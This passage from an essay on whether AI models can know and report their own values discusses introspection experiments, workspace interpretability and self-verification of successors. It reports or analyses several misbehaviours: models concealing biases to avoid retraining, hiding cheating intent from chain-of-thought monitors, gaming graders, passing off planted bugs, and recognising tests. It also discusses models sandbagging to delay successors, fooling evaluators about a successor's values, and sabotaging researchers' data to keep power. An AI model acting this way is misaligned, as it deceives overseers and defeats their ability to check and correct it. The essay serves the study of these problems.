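A model couldn't infer its answer from its choices, because they were in other conversations. Common sense wouldn't help either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers checked this by asking for the same reports from the original models, which had not seen the choices.

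| Correlation of reported weights with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained preferences, reported by the trained model | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after practice at accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Untrained preferences, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice | .71 | .70 |

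Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice by fine-tuning them on correct reports for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The practice examples didn't contain the answers to the test, so the models must already have had information about the weights in the test that they had not been using in their reports. GPT-4o could therefore report more accurately than its correlation of .54 suggested.

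The last two rows cover new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the researchers had not trained. The improvement also appeared for these characters. But an outsider could use common sense to guess their preferences, for example that a poor man will care about price. Practice may have taught the models to turn such guesses into better numbers. Comparing the models' answers with another model's guesses, as Nisbett and Bellows did with observers, would help rule this out.

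The models had privileged access to their preferences compared with someone who knew only what flats are like, but not compared with the experimenters. The weights the computer originally drew correlated at .84 and .87 with the weights the models ended up using, so anyone with the list of original weights could have described the models' preferences better than the models did even after practice.

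Plunkett and colleagues compare the models' results after practice with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The figures are similar, but the people were reporting how they had just made a hundred choices, whereas the models were reporting preferences acquired in training. In that respect, the models' task was closer to reporting a lasting value.

### A label on the jar

The researchers don't claim that the models introspected. The training that taught a model to choose large flats may also have taught it to say that floor space matters. If so, the statement would be correct, but the model wouldn't have examined its preferences to produce it, and the statement might not change if later training changed those preferences.

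The same doubt applies to an earlier study by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, though the examples contained no such descriptions. The models may have had access to their new tendency, or the training may have also given them a matching self-description.

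A model that reports Macbeth's preferences about ceilings might have learned a fact about Macbeth, as a reader would, rather than about itself. In later experiments, the researchers told the models to choose for themselves and got similar results. That makes this explanation less likely, but it doesn't show whether the models' reports came from a learned description of their preferences or from direct access to them.

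To test whether a model's report of its values depends on the process that makes its choices, researchers could change how the model chooses after training. They might add a vector to its activations that makes floor space count for less, and check that its choices change. If its report changes too, the report depends on that process. If the report stays the same, the model is probably repeating a stored description. It is hard to alter the choices without also altering the description, since both may use the same representation of floor space.

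A stored description would still be useful while it was correct. However, further training or a long conversation might change the model's choices without changing the description. The model would then keep giving its old answer as fluently as before.

### Three causes of a false report

Suppose researchers test an AI shopping assistant whose developer also makes laptops. They swap the brand names on pairs of otherwise equal laptops and find that the assistant picks its developer's brand 70 percent of the time. They reword the question and get the same result, so the preference is stable. When they ask the assistant about this preference, it says that brand makes no difference. It could have come to say this in at least three ways.

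A language model may have no access to the preference it is asked about, because nothing it computes while answering gives it usable information about how it chooses. It would then give the answer an assistant would plausibly give. This would be confabulation, like that of the shoppers who denied that the stockings' position had influenced them.

A model may have access to its own values but still give an answer that its developer trained into it. Assistants learn in fine-tuning to describe themselves as fair and helpful, and they can fall back on that description whenever someone asks about bias. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues that found almost perfect agreement between different models' stated values, far more than between people's, although the models often behaved differently from what they said. We would expect this if many developers had trained their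 models to describe themselves in similar ways. Trained answers would also fit Macar and colleagues' finding that Gemma detected many more injected concepts after they removed a pattern associated with refusing.

Or the assistant may conceal the preference, giving a false answer because it has worked out that admitting the bias would lose a sale or lead to retraining. This would be deceit rather than confabulation. We can test for it without settling whether a model can have intentions in the full human sense, by checking whether the expected consequences of the true answer cause the false one.

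All three produce the same sentence, so researchers have to change the situation and see what happens to it.

| What researchers change | No access | Trained self-description | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model practice at accurate reports on other subjects | Still no better than an outsider's guess | Report should improve | May improve, or the model may go on concealing this preference |
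| Ask in a way that avoids the usual answer | Still no better than a guess | Report should improve | False if the model sees where the question leads |
| Change what will follow from an admission | No systematic effect | Little effect | More false reports when an admission is costly |

The practice should use several copies of the assistant with different degrees of bias, as Plunkett and colleagues used different weights. One copy might pick the developer's brand 50 percent of the time and another 90 percent. If every copy still gives the same report after practice, the reports contain no information about the bias. If the reports start to vary with each copy's bias, the information was available all along. Training the assistant to confess to this particular bias would be less informative, because it might only learn to recite the confession.

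Researchers could try to get past a model's usual denial by asking for a number, or by asking how a fictional salesman with the same habits would choose, since a developer has little reason to train a model to deny a fictional salesman's preferences. They could also suppress the internal pattern that produces the denial. If the model then reported its bias accurately, it would already have had access to that bias before the change. But suppressing a denial can also make a model admit to things that aren't true, so the researchers would need to include copies of the model without the bias.

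The most direct test for concealment is to change the consequences of admitting the bias. The researchers might tell some copies of the model that an admission will lead to retraining, and others that the developer already knows about the bias and plans no action. They should keep the question and the person asking it the same, since a model might have learned to give its stock answer only to customers. Even then, a model with nothing to hide could deny the bias more often when told about retraining, because it learned from its training data that people deny things under threat.

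If researchers can read a bias from a model's activations while the model denies having it, the information is present, but the part of the network that writes the answer may not be able to use it. To show that the model is concealing the bias, they would also have to find that it represents the consequences of admitting the bias, and that removing this representation makes its answer true.

A model that conceals a value well is the hardest to identify, because it may recognize the test. It could then give the same false answer whatever the researchers said about retraining, and its reports would look exactly like those of a model that repeats a stock answer or has no access to its values.

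## Is self-opacity general to learned minds?

A shopping assistant that denies favouring its developer's laptops may have no access to that preference. This is the likely explanation if the third step of the argument about AI is right, because that step attributes people's failures of self-knowledge to something all learned minds share. Two simple cases count against learning itself, the obvious candidate for that shared feature.

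Suppose an estate agent uses past sales to fit a formula for the price of a flat:

price = 20,000 + 4,000 × area − 1,500 × minutes' walk to the station

A computer learned the three numbers from data, yet anyone can see how the formula predicts a price. An extra square metre adds 4,000, and an extra minute's walk subtracts 1,500. The formula can't introspect, but a programmer could add a line of code that prints these numbers whenever someone asks for a reason. The program's explanations of its prices would then be complete and correct.

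People wrote every rule in an old chess program, and a compiler then translated the rules into machine code, dropping the names and comments that explained them. The program may play a strong game, but it can't report why it moved its bishop, because nobody wrote a part that could. So learning isn't necessary for self-opacity. It isn't sufficient either, since a learned system can be easy to read.

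A formula with three numbers differs from a large network, which spreads what it has learned over billions of weights. No single weight means much by itself, so the weights are hard to read, for the network as well as for its makers. But the models that chose flats as Macbeth also stored their preferences this way, and they still reported them fairly accurately, whether or not they were introspecting.

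A better candidate would have to weaken the link between the causes of a system's behavior and its self-reports. Theories of human self-ignorance suggest several such candidates.

### No reward for the right explanation

Natural selection may have improved our choices while doing little for our explanations of them, because a choice can help us survive and reproduce whether or not we know why we made it. Someone who avoids a berry that once made her ill still benefits if she thinks its colour puts her off when it is actually the smell.

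This can't be true of every self-report, because people often gain from telling each other accurately where it hurts or how sure they are. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues found in 2010 that two people looking for a faint pattern on a screen did better together than the better of the two did alone, as long as they were about equally good at the task and could discuss how confident they were. Selection may have favoured accurate reports of passing states like these. It is much less likely to have favoured the ability to notice a preference for whichever stockings are on the right.

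This explanation applies to a language model's initial training, which rewards the model for predicting what a person would write. This training does not penalize a model for saying it carried the 1 when it added in some other way. Without a reward for an ability, we have no particular reason to expect it, but it can still arise as a by-product, as the detection of injected concepts did in Gemma and OLMo.

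### Reasons for other people

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. If so, a reason serves its purpose when a listener accepts it, even if it never influenced the speaker.

Mercier later tested part of this idea with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall, the last two of whom had run the swapped-faces experiment. They asked people to solve short reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own justifications as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't spot the trick rejected their own argument, and rejection was more likely if the original answer had been wrong. People therefore seem to hold an argument to a lower standard when they are the ones making it. The experiment doesn't show whether the reasons people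 gave had produced their answers.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-ignorance can be useful. A liar may give himself away by looking nervous or struggling to keep his story straight, but someone who believes his own false story has nothing to hide. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele found some support for this in 2019. People who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test became more confident that they had, and greater confidence made them more convincing.

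A language model may be under pressure to give persuasive reasons, depending on its training. Human raters can't see how a model reached its answer, so if they reward explanations that sound right, they will sometimes reward false ones. Trivers's explanation of self-deception also requires that knowing the truth makes a lie less effective. A model has no physical signs of lying to hide, and it can probably write a false sales pitch as smoothly as a true one.

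Developers might recreate this pressure by accident. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for revealing in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. This doesn't show that it had lost track of what it was doing. But if developers penalized every internal sign of deceit they could find, training might favour a model that misled people without representing that it was doing so.

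### Interpreting oneself like a stranger

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 1993 that children learn about their own minds the same way they learn about other people's. With Janet Astington, she had shown three-year-olds a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, many said pencils. They tended to make the same mistake about what another child would think.

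Carruthers (2011), in *The Opacity of Mind*, extends this idea to adults. On this theory, as Rimkevičius explains in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, people find out what they themselves think with the same abilities they use to work out what others think. The faculty that interprets other people receives only sensory information, such as what we see and hear. When we turn it on ourselves, it can also use mental images and words we say silently to ourselves, but it never receives a decision or a judgment directly. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014) describes the interpretation as swift and unconscious, which would explain why people don't notice they are doing it.

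On this theory, people can still know themselves better than observers do. Someone choosing between flats may silently say "too far from work", and an observer can't hear that. The theory is therefore compatible with the advantage that Morris and colleagues found. A harder test is whether anyone can understand themselves without being able to understand other people. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in 2003 that some autistic people can, but Carruthers disputes their reading of the evidence.

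A language model might also interpret itself as it would a stranger, since it learned to write about many people before it learned to write as an assistant. But using the same faculty to interpret oneself and others doesn't have to cause mistakes. If the faculty received a person's decisions directly, she could interpret herself very well. In Carruthers's theory, the mind is opaque to itself only because the faculty receives so little information about it. That restriction comes from how the brain is organized, like the blind spot in the eye. A neural network doesn't have to share it, because its later layers can use whatever the earlier ones computed. We therefore need to know how much of that information a model uses when it talks about itself.

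### A Spanish text that the model calls French

According to *global workspace theory*, many specialized processes run in the brain at once without our awareness. A few of their results enter a shared "workspace", where other parts of the brain, including those that produce speech, can use them. If this is right, a person could report what is in the workspace but not most of what shapes her behaviour.

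Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They calculated how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the words the model wrote next or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a vector for each word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging picks out words the model is ready to use in many situations, not just the word it is about to write.

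To see how strongly a word is present in a set of activations, we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (2, −1), the vector for "ant" is (−1, 2), and the current activations are (3, 1). The scores are

spider: 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5

ant: −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1

so the model is much readier to talk about spiders. The researchers call the part of the activations that a small number of these word vectors can account for the *J-space*. (The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of such effects.)

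When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in its J-space, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the answer changed from 8 to 6. So the model was using the unspoken word to work out its answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model's reports depend specifically on the J-space. They asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part with another concept's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the outside part at the same strength did so in only 5 percent.

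Much of what the model does bypasses this small part. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Like P.S., who pointed to the shovel because of the snow, the model could act on information that its answers contradicted.

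However, the model can bring information into its J-space when a question requires it, whereas P.S.'s left hemisphere had no comparable way to find out about the snow. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Altering those numbers changed the answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke the lines.

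Gurnee and colleagues also found a hint that models describe themselves and others in the same way, as Carruthers says humans do. Suppressing part of the J-space made three Claude models describe their own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect on their descriptions of how someone feels when opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years.

### What the J-space leaves out

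In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache compare these results with choice blindness and with Claude's false account of how it adds. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They think the J-space has similar blind spots but say nobody has documented this well enough yet.

People can hold only a few things in mind for a few seconds, whereas a language model can use activations stored from much earlier in a conversation. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1 percent of components best suited to carrying J-space contents from earlier words to later ones, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 percent. A model may therefore have better access to its recent past than someone holding the wrong photograph, but only if the relevant information entered the J-space.

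Even when information is in the J-space, the model doesn't necessarily know how it arrived at it. The model can use the word "spider" to identify the animal it is thinking of, but not to work out how it got from webs to spiders. Similarly, the man who remembers his mother's maiden name doesn't know how he recalled it.

It is less clear whether a lasting value would appear in the J-space. One model that Gurnee and colleagues examined had learned to exploit biases in the automatic grader used to train it, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. But its training had also taught it to believe that those biases existed, so the words may have come from what it had learned about the grader rather than from access to its own motives. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might become so automatic that it bypasses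 the J-space, as the line breaks do. The assistant's preference for its developer's laptops could be such a habit.

The method has other limits. It can find only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. It found almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the network, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the method can't read them. The researchers chose the vectors for their effect on the model's words, so some connection between the J-space and the model's reports was inevitable. The same vectors also affect the model's silent reasoning, which is more surprising.

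Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which includes Dehaene and Naccache's comments and two others. In one, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that Claude can report and reason with some of its representations far more easily than others. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace, because they could depend on separate mechanisms with little in common. If so, a model might have good access to its arithmetic but none to its preferences. In the other, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, says he replicated the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the method to miss some concepts and detect others that aren't there.

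### A program that knows its own text

Perhaps self-opacity has a deeper source, and no system could ever fully know itself. A complete description of a system seems to need a description of that description, then a description of that one, and so on without end. But a short instruction avoids the problem:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

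Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do the same and then work with the result. Suppose a program *f* takes two inputs, the text of some program and some other data *y*. Kleene's recursion theorem says that there is a program *e* for which

e(y) = f(e, y)

*e* does to its own text what *f* does to the text it receives. For example, if *f* counts the lines in a program, *e* counts its own lines without being given a copy of itself.

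But having a copy of one's own code is different from understanding what it does. Imagine a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A student could write it in ten lines and understand every line. Yet for more than 250 years, mathematicians failed to settle whether such a number exists, so they couldn't say whether the program would ever stop. Giving the program a copy of its own code wouldn't settle the question either. Likewise, a model with a complete list of its weights would still have to work out what they make it do.

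Another result, which Henry Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out even that. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever delete a certain file. We can write a program that obtains its own text by Kleene's method and gives it to the checker. The program then stops without deleting the file if the checker predicts that it will delete it, and deletes the file if the checker predicts that it won't, so the checker is wrong about this program.

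Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. No single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. But we can still prove things about particular programs. For example, the estate agent's formula always gives a higher price for a larger flat at the same distance from the station, because 4,000 is greater than zero. A checker can also be reliable if it is allowed to answer "I can't tell" sometimes. An ordinary shopping assistant, unlike the program that defeated the checker, isn't built to do the opposite of what someone predicts.

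For a language model, the practical obstacle is different. It performs a fixed amount of computation for each word, so in principle we could discover which laptop it is likeliest to recommend in response to every possible prompt of 20 words by trying them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of prompts is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

which is far too many to try. This would be just as difficult for an outsider as for the model, and so would the problem that Rice described. Neither gives a system any special difficulty in knowing itself. Nor does a model need to know all its possible answers to know that it favours one brand.

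### Paying for accurate self-reports

A developer can check a model's self-report and reward it directly for being correct, whereas natural selection could favor correct explanations only if they helped people survive or reproduce.

Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability *p* that its answer is right. The developer imposes a penalty of

(p − result)²

where the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets 70 percent of such questions right and says 0.7 each time, its average penalty is 0.21. If it boasts and says 0.95, the penalty rises to 0.27. The average is lowest when it states its true rate of success, so this training favours an accurate report.

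Accurate reports about values are harder to reward because the developer first needs to measure the values, as Plunkett and colleagues did before giving their models practice at reporting them. If the developer rewards reports for sounding candid, the model could learn to sound candid without becoming more accurate.

*How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, an essay, argues that ordinary training may already encourage something like introspection. Users sometimes write replies on a model's behalf to get past its safety training, so developers train models to disown replies that are out of character. A model could do this by checking what it had been about to say. Training on long programming tasks may also teach a model to notice when it isn't making progress. The essay describes two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that said their conversation was going stale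 and then changed the subject.

The second example is weak evidence of introspection, because anyone reading the conversation could have noticed it was repetitive. The essay also acknowledges that newer Claude models still claim to carry the 1. A model could therefore learn to track its intentions because training rewarded it, and still invent explanations of its arithmetic.

Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning affects how a model monitors itself. They asked Claude to choose between two options when neither was obviously right, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then made it begin its reply by choosing the one it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, much more strongly than in the same model before fine-tuning. Yet in 88 percent of cases, Claude went on to argue for the forced option. Fine-tuning had given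 the model an internal signal that something conflicted with its preference, but hadn't taught it to report the conflict.

In another test, the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. It usually failed, and the word "damn" appeared in its J-space in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent before fine-tuning. The model seems to have noticed its failure, but the researchers accept that the instruction alone might have prompted the word.

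Developers can also change a model's behaviour to match what it says about itself. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on the principles that applied when it was interrupted in the middle of a task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about programming work in which an agent had planted a bug and passed it off as a discovery. On a scale from 0 (admitting the deception) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the words about ethics that training had added to its J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

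The people who explained a reversed political opinion similarly moved towards it. If this kind of training works more widely, a model's statement that it values honesty could become true because developers trained it to say so. But the researchers tested the training on only one small model, using two measures of honesty. They measured the model's behaviour, but not whether it could tell that it had changed.

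### Which causes carry over

The proposed causes of human self-opacity apply to language models to very different degrees.

| Cause in people | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Accurate explanations brought little reward | True of training on text, but developers can change it |
| Persuasive reasons won approval | Depends on what raters reward |
| Believing a lie made it easier to tell | Peculiar to people, unless developers penalize internal signs of deceit |
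| People interpret themselves from sensory evidence | A model may interpret itself as it does others, but the restriction to the senses is human |
| Only some information reaches speech | Carries over, although a question can bring in more |

The last cause offers the best chance that the third and fourth steps of the argument are both true on the same reading. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems develop something like a workspace because it is useful for many processes to share a result stored in a common form. If they are right, other complex minds might develop one too, and would find it easier to talk about its contents than about the rest of their processing.

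However, brains and language models are not independent examples, because models learn from human writing, which contains only what people could put into words. A model might separate what it can say from what it can't partly because its training text reflects that separation in people. Researchers could test this by looking for a workspace in a network that had learned to play games or control a robot without any human language.

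Even if every learned mind has a workspace, it doesn't follow that an AI cannot learn its values by introspection, which is the fifth step. A limited workspace implies only that some of what drives the AI will be missing from its reports. A value might be missing, as the length of a line is while the model is simply writing, and still become available when someone asks about it.

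## From introspection to self-verification

Suppose the fifth step is right after all, and an AI can learn nothing about its values by introspection. According to the sixth step, the AI then cannot perform *self-verification*, which means checking, by any method, that it or its successor has the values it is supposed to have.

That doesn't follow, because self-knowledge can also come from outside evidence. If the developer gave the shopping assistant a copy of itself, it could swap the brand names and count the copy's recommendations. Its own denials wouldn't affect the count. The sixth step could still be true if such methods work badly, so we need to know how well they work.

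### Experiments that people can't run on themselves

People can study themselves from the outside too. Lena could go through her phone calls and count her lies. But she can't go back to one of those calls, make the client friendlier, and see whether she would have told the truth.

An AI with access to its own files could test why it recommended a laptop by returning a copy of itself to that moment and changing only the brand name. If changing the brand changes the recommendation and rerunning the original version doesn't, the brand made the difference. Nisbett and Ross said that people see only one version of each situation in life, but an AI could see as many as it liked. It could also test thousands of copies at once and examine their weights and activations with the tools researchers used to trace how Claude adds.

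A commenter on the forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an AI might also be able to run and change the program that created it. For example, the assistant could repeat its training without the developer's advertisements and see whether the bias disappears. Someone who wonders whether her parents made her stingy can't grow up again with different parents. Training a large model is expensive, though, so an AI could probably run only a few such experiments.

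Studying its own files doesn't give an AI privileged access to its values, because anyone else with the same files could get the same results. This lets other people check its work. But the AI also needs the skill to interpret what it finds, and nobody yet has enough skill to read a value from billions of weights.

The AI also has to know what to vary. Swapping brand names would not reveal that it prefers whichever laptop comes first in the list. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect in their study only by accident.

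### How much a self-report is worth

We can compare asking an AI about a value with testing it. All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.

Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure that it has a certain value, V, because its developers trained it to. It then asks a copy of itself. Copies of an AI that has V say so 95 percent of the time. But copies of an AI without V also claim to have it 80 percent of the time, because both kinds of AI have learned the same flattering description of themselves. After a report of V, the probability that the AI has it is

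(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose the AI instead runs a test of behaviour. An AI with V still passes 95 percent of the time, but an AI without it passes only 20 percent of the time. This 20 percent is the test's *false-positive rate*. After a pass, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 0.98

The report reduces the chance that the AI lacks V from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent, and the test reduces it to about 2.3 percent.

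The report would have been more informative if the AI had denied having V. An AI denies having V 5 percent of the time if it has V and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't, so a denial would lower the probability of V from 0.90 to 0.69. An AI should therefore take its admissions that it lacks a good value more seriously than its claims to have one.

Asking a hundred copies would add little if the same learned description produced all their answers. The AI also has to measure the false-positive rate, which requires copies that it knows lack V. It could make some by training different values into different copies, much as Plunkett and colleagues trained different preferences into GPT-4o. But a copy trained to be dishonest may be easier to catch than one that became dishonest by accident, in which case the real false-positive rate would be higher than the measured one.

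### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the AI puts copies of itself through 10,000 independent trials of honesty, and none of them lies. If the true rate of lying is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. If the true rate were any higher, the AI would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no lies, so it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.03 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

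Even at that rate, an AI that makes a million decisions a day could lie 300 times a day. To get the limit down to one in a million, it would need about 3 million clean trials. An AI might be able to run that many tests on itself, though a person never could.

The trials also have to be independent. If the AI writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, but the wording never affects what the copies do, it has effectively run only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3 percent.

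Even if the trials are independent, the limit applies only to situations like those tested. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes a real AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so it was worth collecting every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests. Even ten thousand trials with too few keys would not have revealed this preference, which would have shown up in a single trial with too many.

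A careful AI might think of varying the number of keys, but it can't put copies into every situation that matters. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives an extreme example when describing the argument it opposes. An AI that controlled the world could replace people with puppets that praise it, and nobody could have offered it that option during training. An AI that wants its successors to stay in control needs to know how they would behave with that much power, and it can test this only in simulation.

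### Copies with the same fault

The shopping assistant might ask a copy of itself to judge whether each of its recommendations was fair. If it favours its developer's laptops because it overrates their keyboards, the copy will overrate the keyboards too and approve the recommendations. Similarly, someone who proofreads her own letter will miss the words she doesn't know how to spell. A test can reliably catch most kinds of fault and still miss nearly every case of a fault that the checker shares.

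Counting brand names avoids this, because an opinion about keyboards doesn't affect the count. An AI should therefore prefer tests that require little judgment, or use a judge that other people trained on different data. Testing whether a tactful answer was also honest is harder, because it requires judgment, and a separately trained judge might have learned the same mistake from the same human writing.

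The problem can get worse over several generations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when an AI revises the process by which it improves itself, the revised process may use looser standards for accepting later versions. A fault could in this way weaken the test that would have caught it. After such a revision, researchers have to recheck what they had established about the old process.

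Copies might also recognize that they are in a test and behave better than usual. Suppose they recognize nine tests in ten and never lie in those. Then only about 1,000 of the 10,000 trials provide evidence of how copies behave when they take a situation to be real, and the upper limit on how often they lie in such situations rises to about 0.3 percent. If they recognize every test, the trials provide no evidence of this.

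An AI will find it hard to write a test that fools a copy of itself, because the copy is just as good at spotting fakes. But the AI can improve its odds by taking situations from records of its real work, and by trying a thousand drafts on other copies and keeping the ones that fool them. Those copies might claim to be fooled when they aren't, so it would also help if the AI could tell from their activations whether they had recognized the test.

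A successful check would not necessarily reassure anyone else. One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers a model the option of giving its successor the model's own values while making evaluators think the successor follows the official specification. An AI that chose this option might verify its successor carefully, but against its own values rather than the specification, so its developers would have to do their own checking.

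### A successor built to the wrong description

So far, the AI has known which value it was looking for. An AI that wants to pass on whatever values it actually has must first find out what they are. If it relies on a confabulated description of itself, it can make a mistake that later tests won't catch.

Suppose an AI that distributes a charity's money says it wants to save as many lives as possible. But it consistently funds projects with quick, visible results, even when slower ones would save more lives. It then trains a more capable successor on a written account of its values, and the training works perfectly. The successor cancels the quick projects and funds the slower ones. It follows the written account, but it doesn't have the values that guided the original's choices.

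This way of shaping a successor is plausible. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that training a model on text about AI can lead it to behave as the text describes.

If the original compares its successor with the description, the successor will pass every test. To discover the mistake, the original has to compare the successor's choices with its own. It could give both the same 10,000 grant applications and count how often they disagree. The original doesn't have to describe its values for this test, so a bad description can't affect the result.

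However, the successor might reject a project that the original would accept either because it has different values or because it is clever enough to see that the project would fail. To find out which, the original could ask for the successor's forecasts and see whether they change its own decision. But the more capable the successor becomes, the more often the original will be unable to check those forecasts, and the original builds a successor to do things it can't do itself.

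When the original discovers the difference, it might also prefer the described values to its own. Lena might be delighted to have a successor who actually told the truth, and the charity's donors might be pleased too. A successor built from a mistaken description doesn't preserve the original's values, but people may well prefer the values in the description.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they have met people who want to convince an AI that it is trying to build a wonderful future, so that it will rebuild itself to match that belief. They think this plan is fairly foolish, because turning alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing is hard, and an AI clever enough to do it reliably would probably notice that someone was fooling it.

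This is a good reply to people who plan to trick a superhuman AI, but it is less convincing for a less capable AI that trains a successor on an honest but mistaken account of itself. Developers already train models on written descriptions of good behaviour without being able to read the weights, so an AI could train a successor this way without the skill needed to discover the mistake. There would also be no deception for the AI to detect.

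### The AI that waits

Salib argues that an AI in this position has good reason not to build the successor yet. Suppose developers train an AI with a score that rises whenever it makes a paper clip. The AI makes paper clips by bending metal, and comes to value the bending for its own sake. It could train a stronger successor using the same score, because the score is code that it can find and copy. But the successor might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient, and come to value casting instead. The successor would score higher than the original, but the original would see it as a dangerous failure that used up metal for the wrong purpose.

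To pass on its goal of bending metal, the original AI would have to find that goal among its weights, and Salib sees no reason why it should be better at this than its makers. It could avoid the search by copying all its weights exactly, but he warns that if the AI values only the metal it bends itself, each copy will be a competitor.

Salib then considers the order in which an AI would acquire the relevant abilities. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, but only a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody knows how to ensure that a much more powerful one shares its maker's goals. If AIs also solve the easier problems first, an AI that can improve itself will already understand the danger, and it will wait until it can improve itself safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the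 decision is up to the AIs.

The argument works only if the AI knows how little it knows about itself. Salib assumes that it will know it has goals and realize that its successor's goals might differ. A confabulating AI could meet both conditions and still go ahead with building a successor. Asked what it values, it answers "paper clips", which is also what the score rewards, so it concludes that it can pass on its goal by copying the score. Most of the people who failed to notice the swapped faces said that they would have noticed such a trick. If AIs resemble people in this way, we should expect less caution from them than Salib does, because the lack of self-knowledge that gives an AI reason to hesitate also makes that reason hard for it to notice.

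Salib could answer that the AI can learn of the danger without introspection, by reading about trained systems that learned the wrong goal. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain how these risks apply to AIs that build other AIs. A sensible AI would conclude that its own account of its goals might be wrong too. This is probably the best defence of his view, but it requires the AI to apply a general finding to itself even when its own answer seems obviously right. The shoppers who denied that an item's position had affected their choice show how hard that can be.

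Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short forum post, claims that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals. People are a counterexample, since Salib himself mentions that the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from the technology they were developing. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* claims more modestly that an advanced AI might be reluctant to create its successor without robust guarantees, and might deliberately work badly to delay it.

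If Salib is right, an AI that wants lasting control can't yet get it through more capable successors. It would have to hold on to power with its present abilities and prevent anyone else from building something stronger. He suggests that AIs might stop researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

### Small steps and careless rivals

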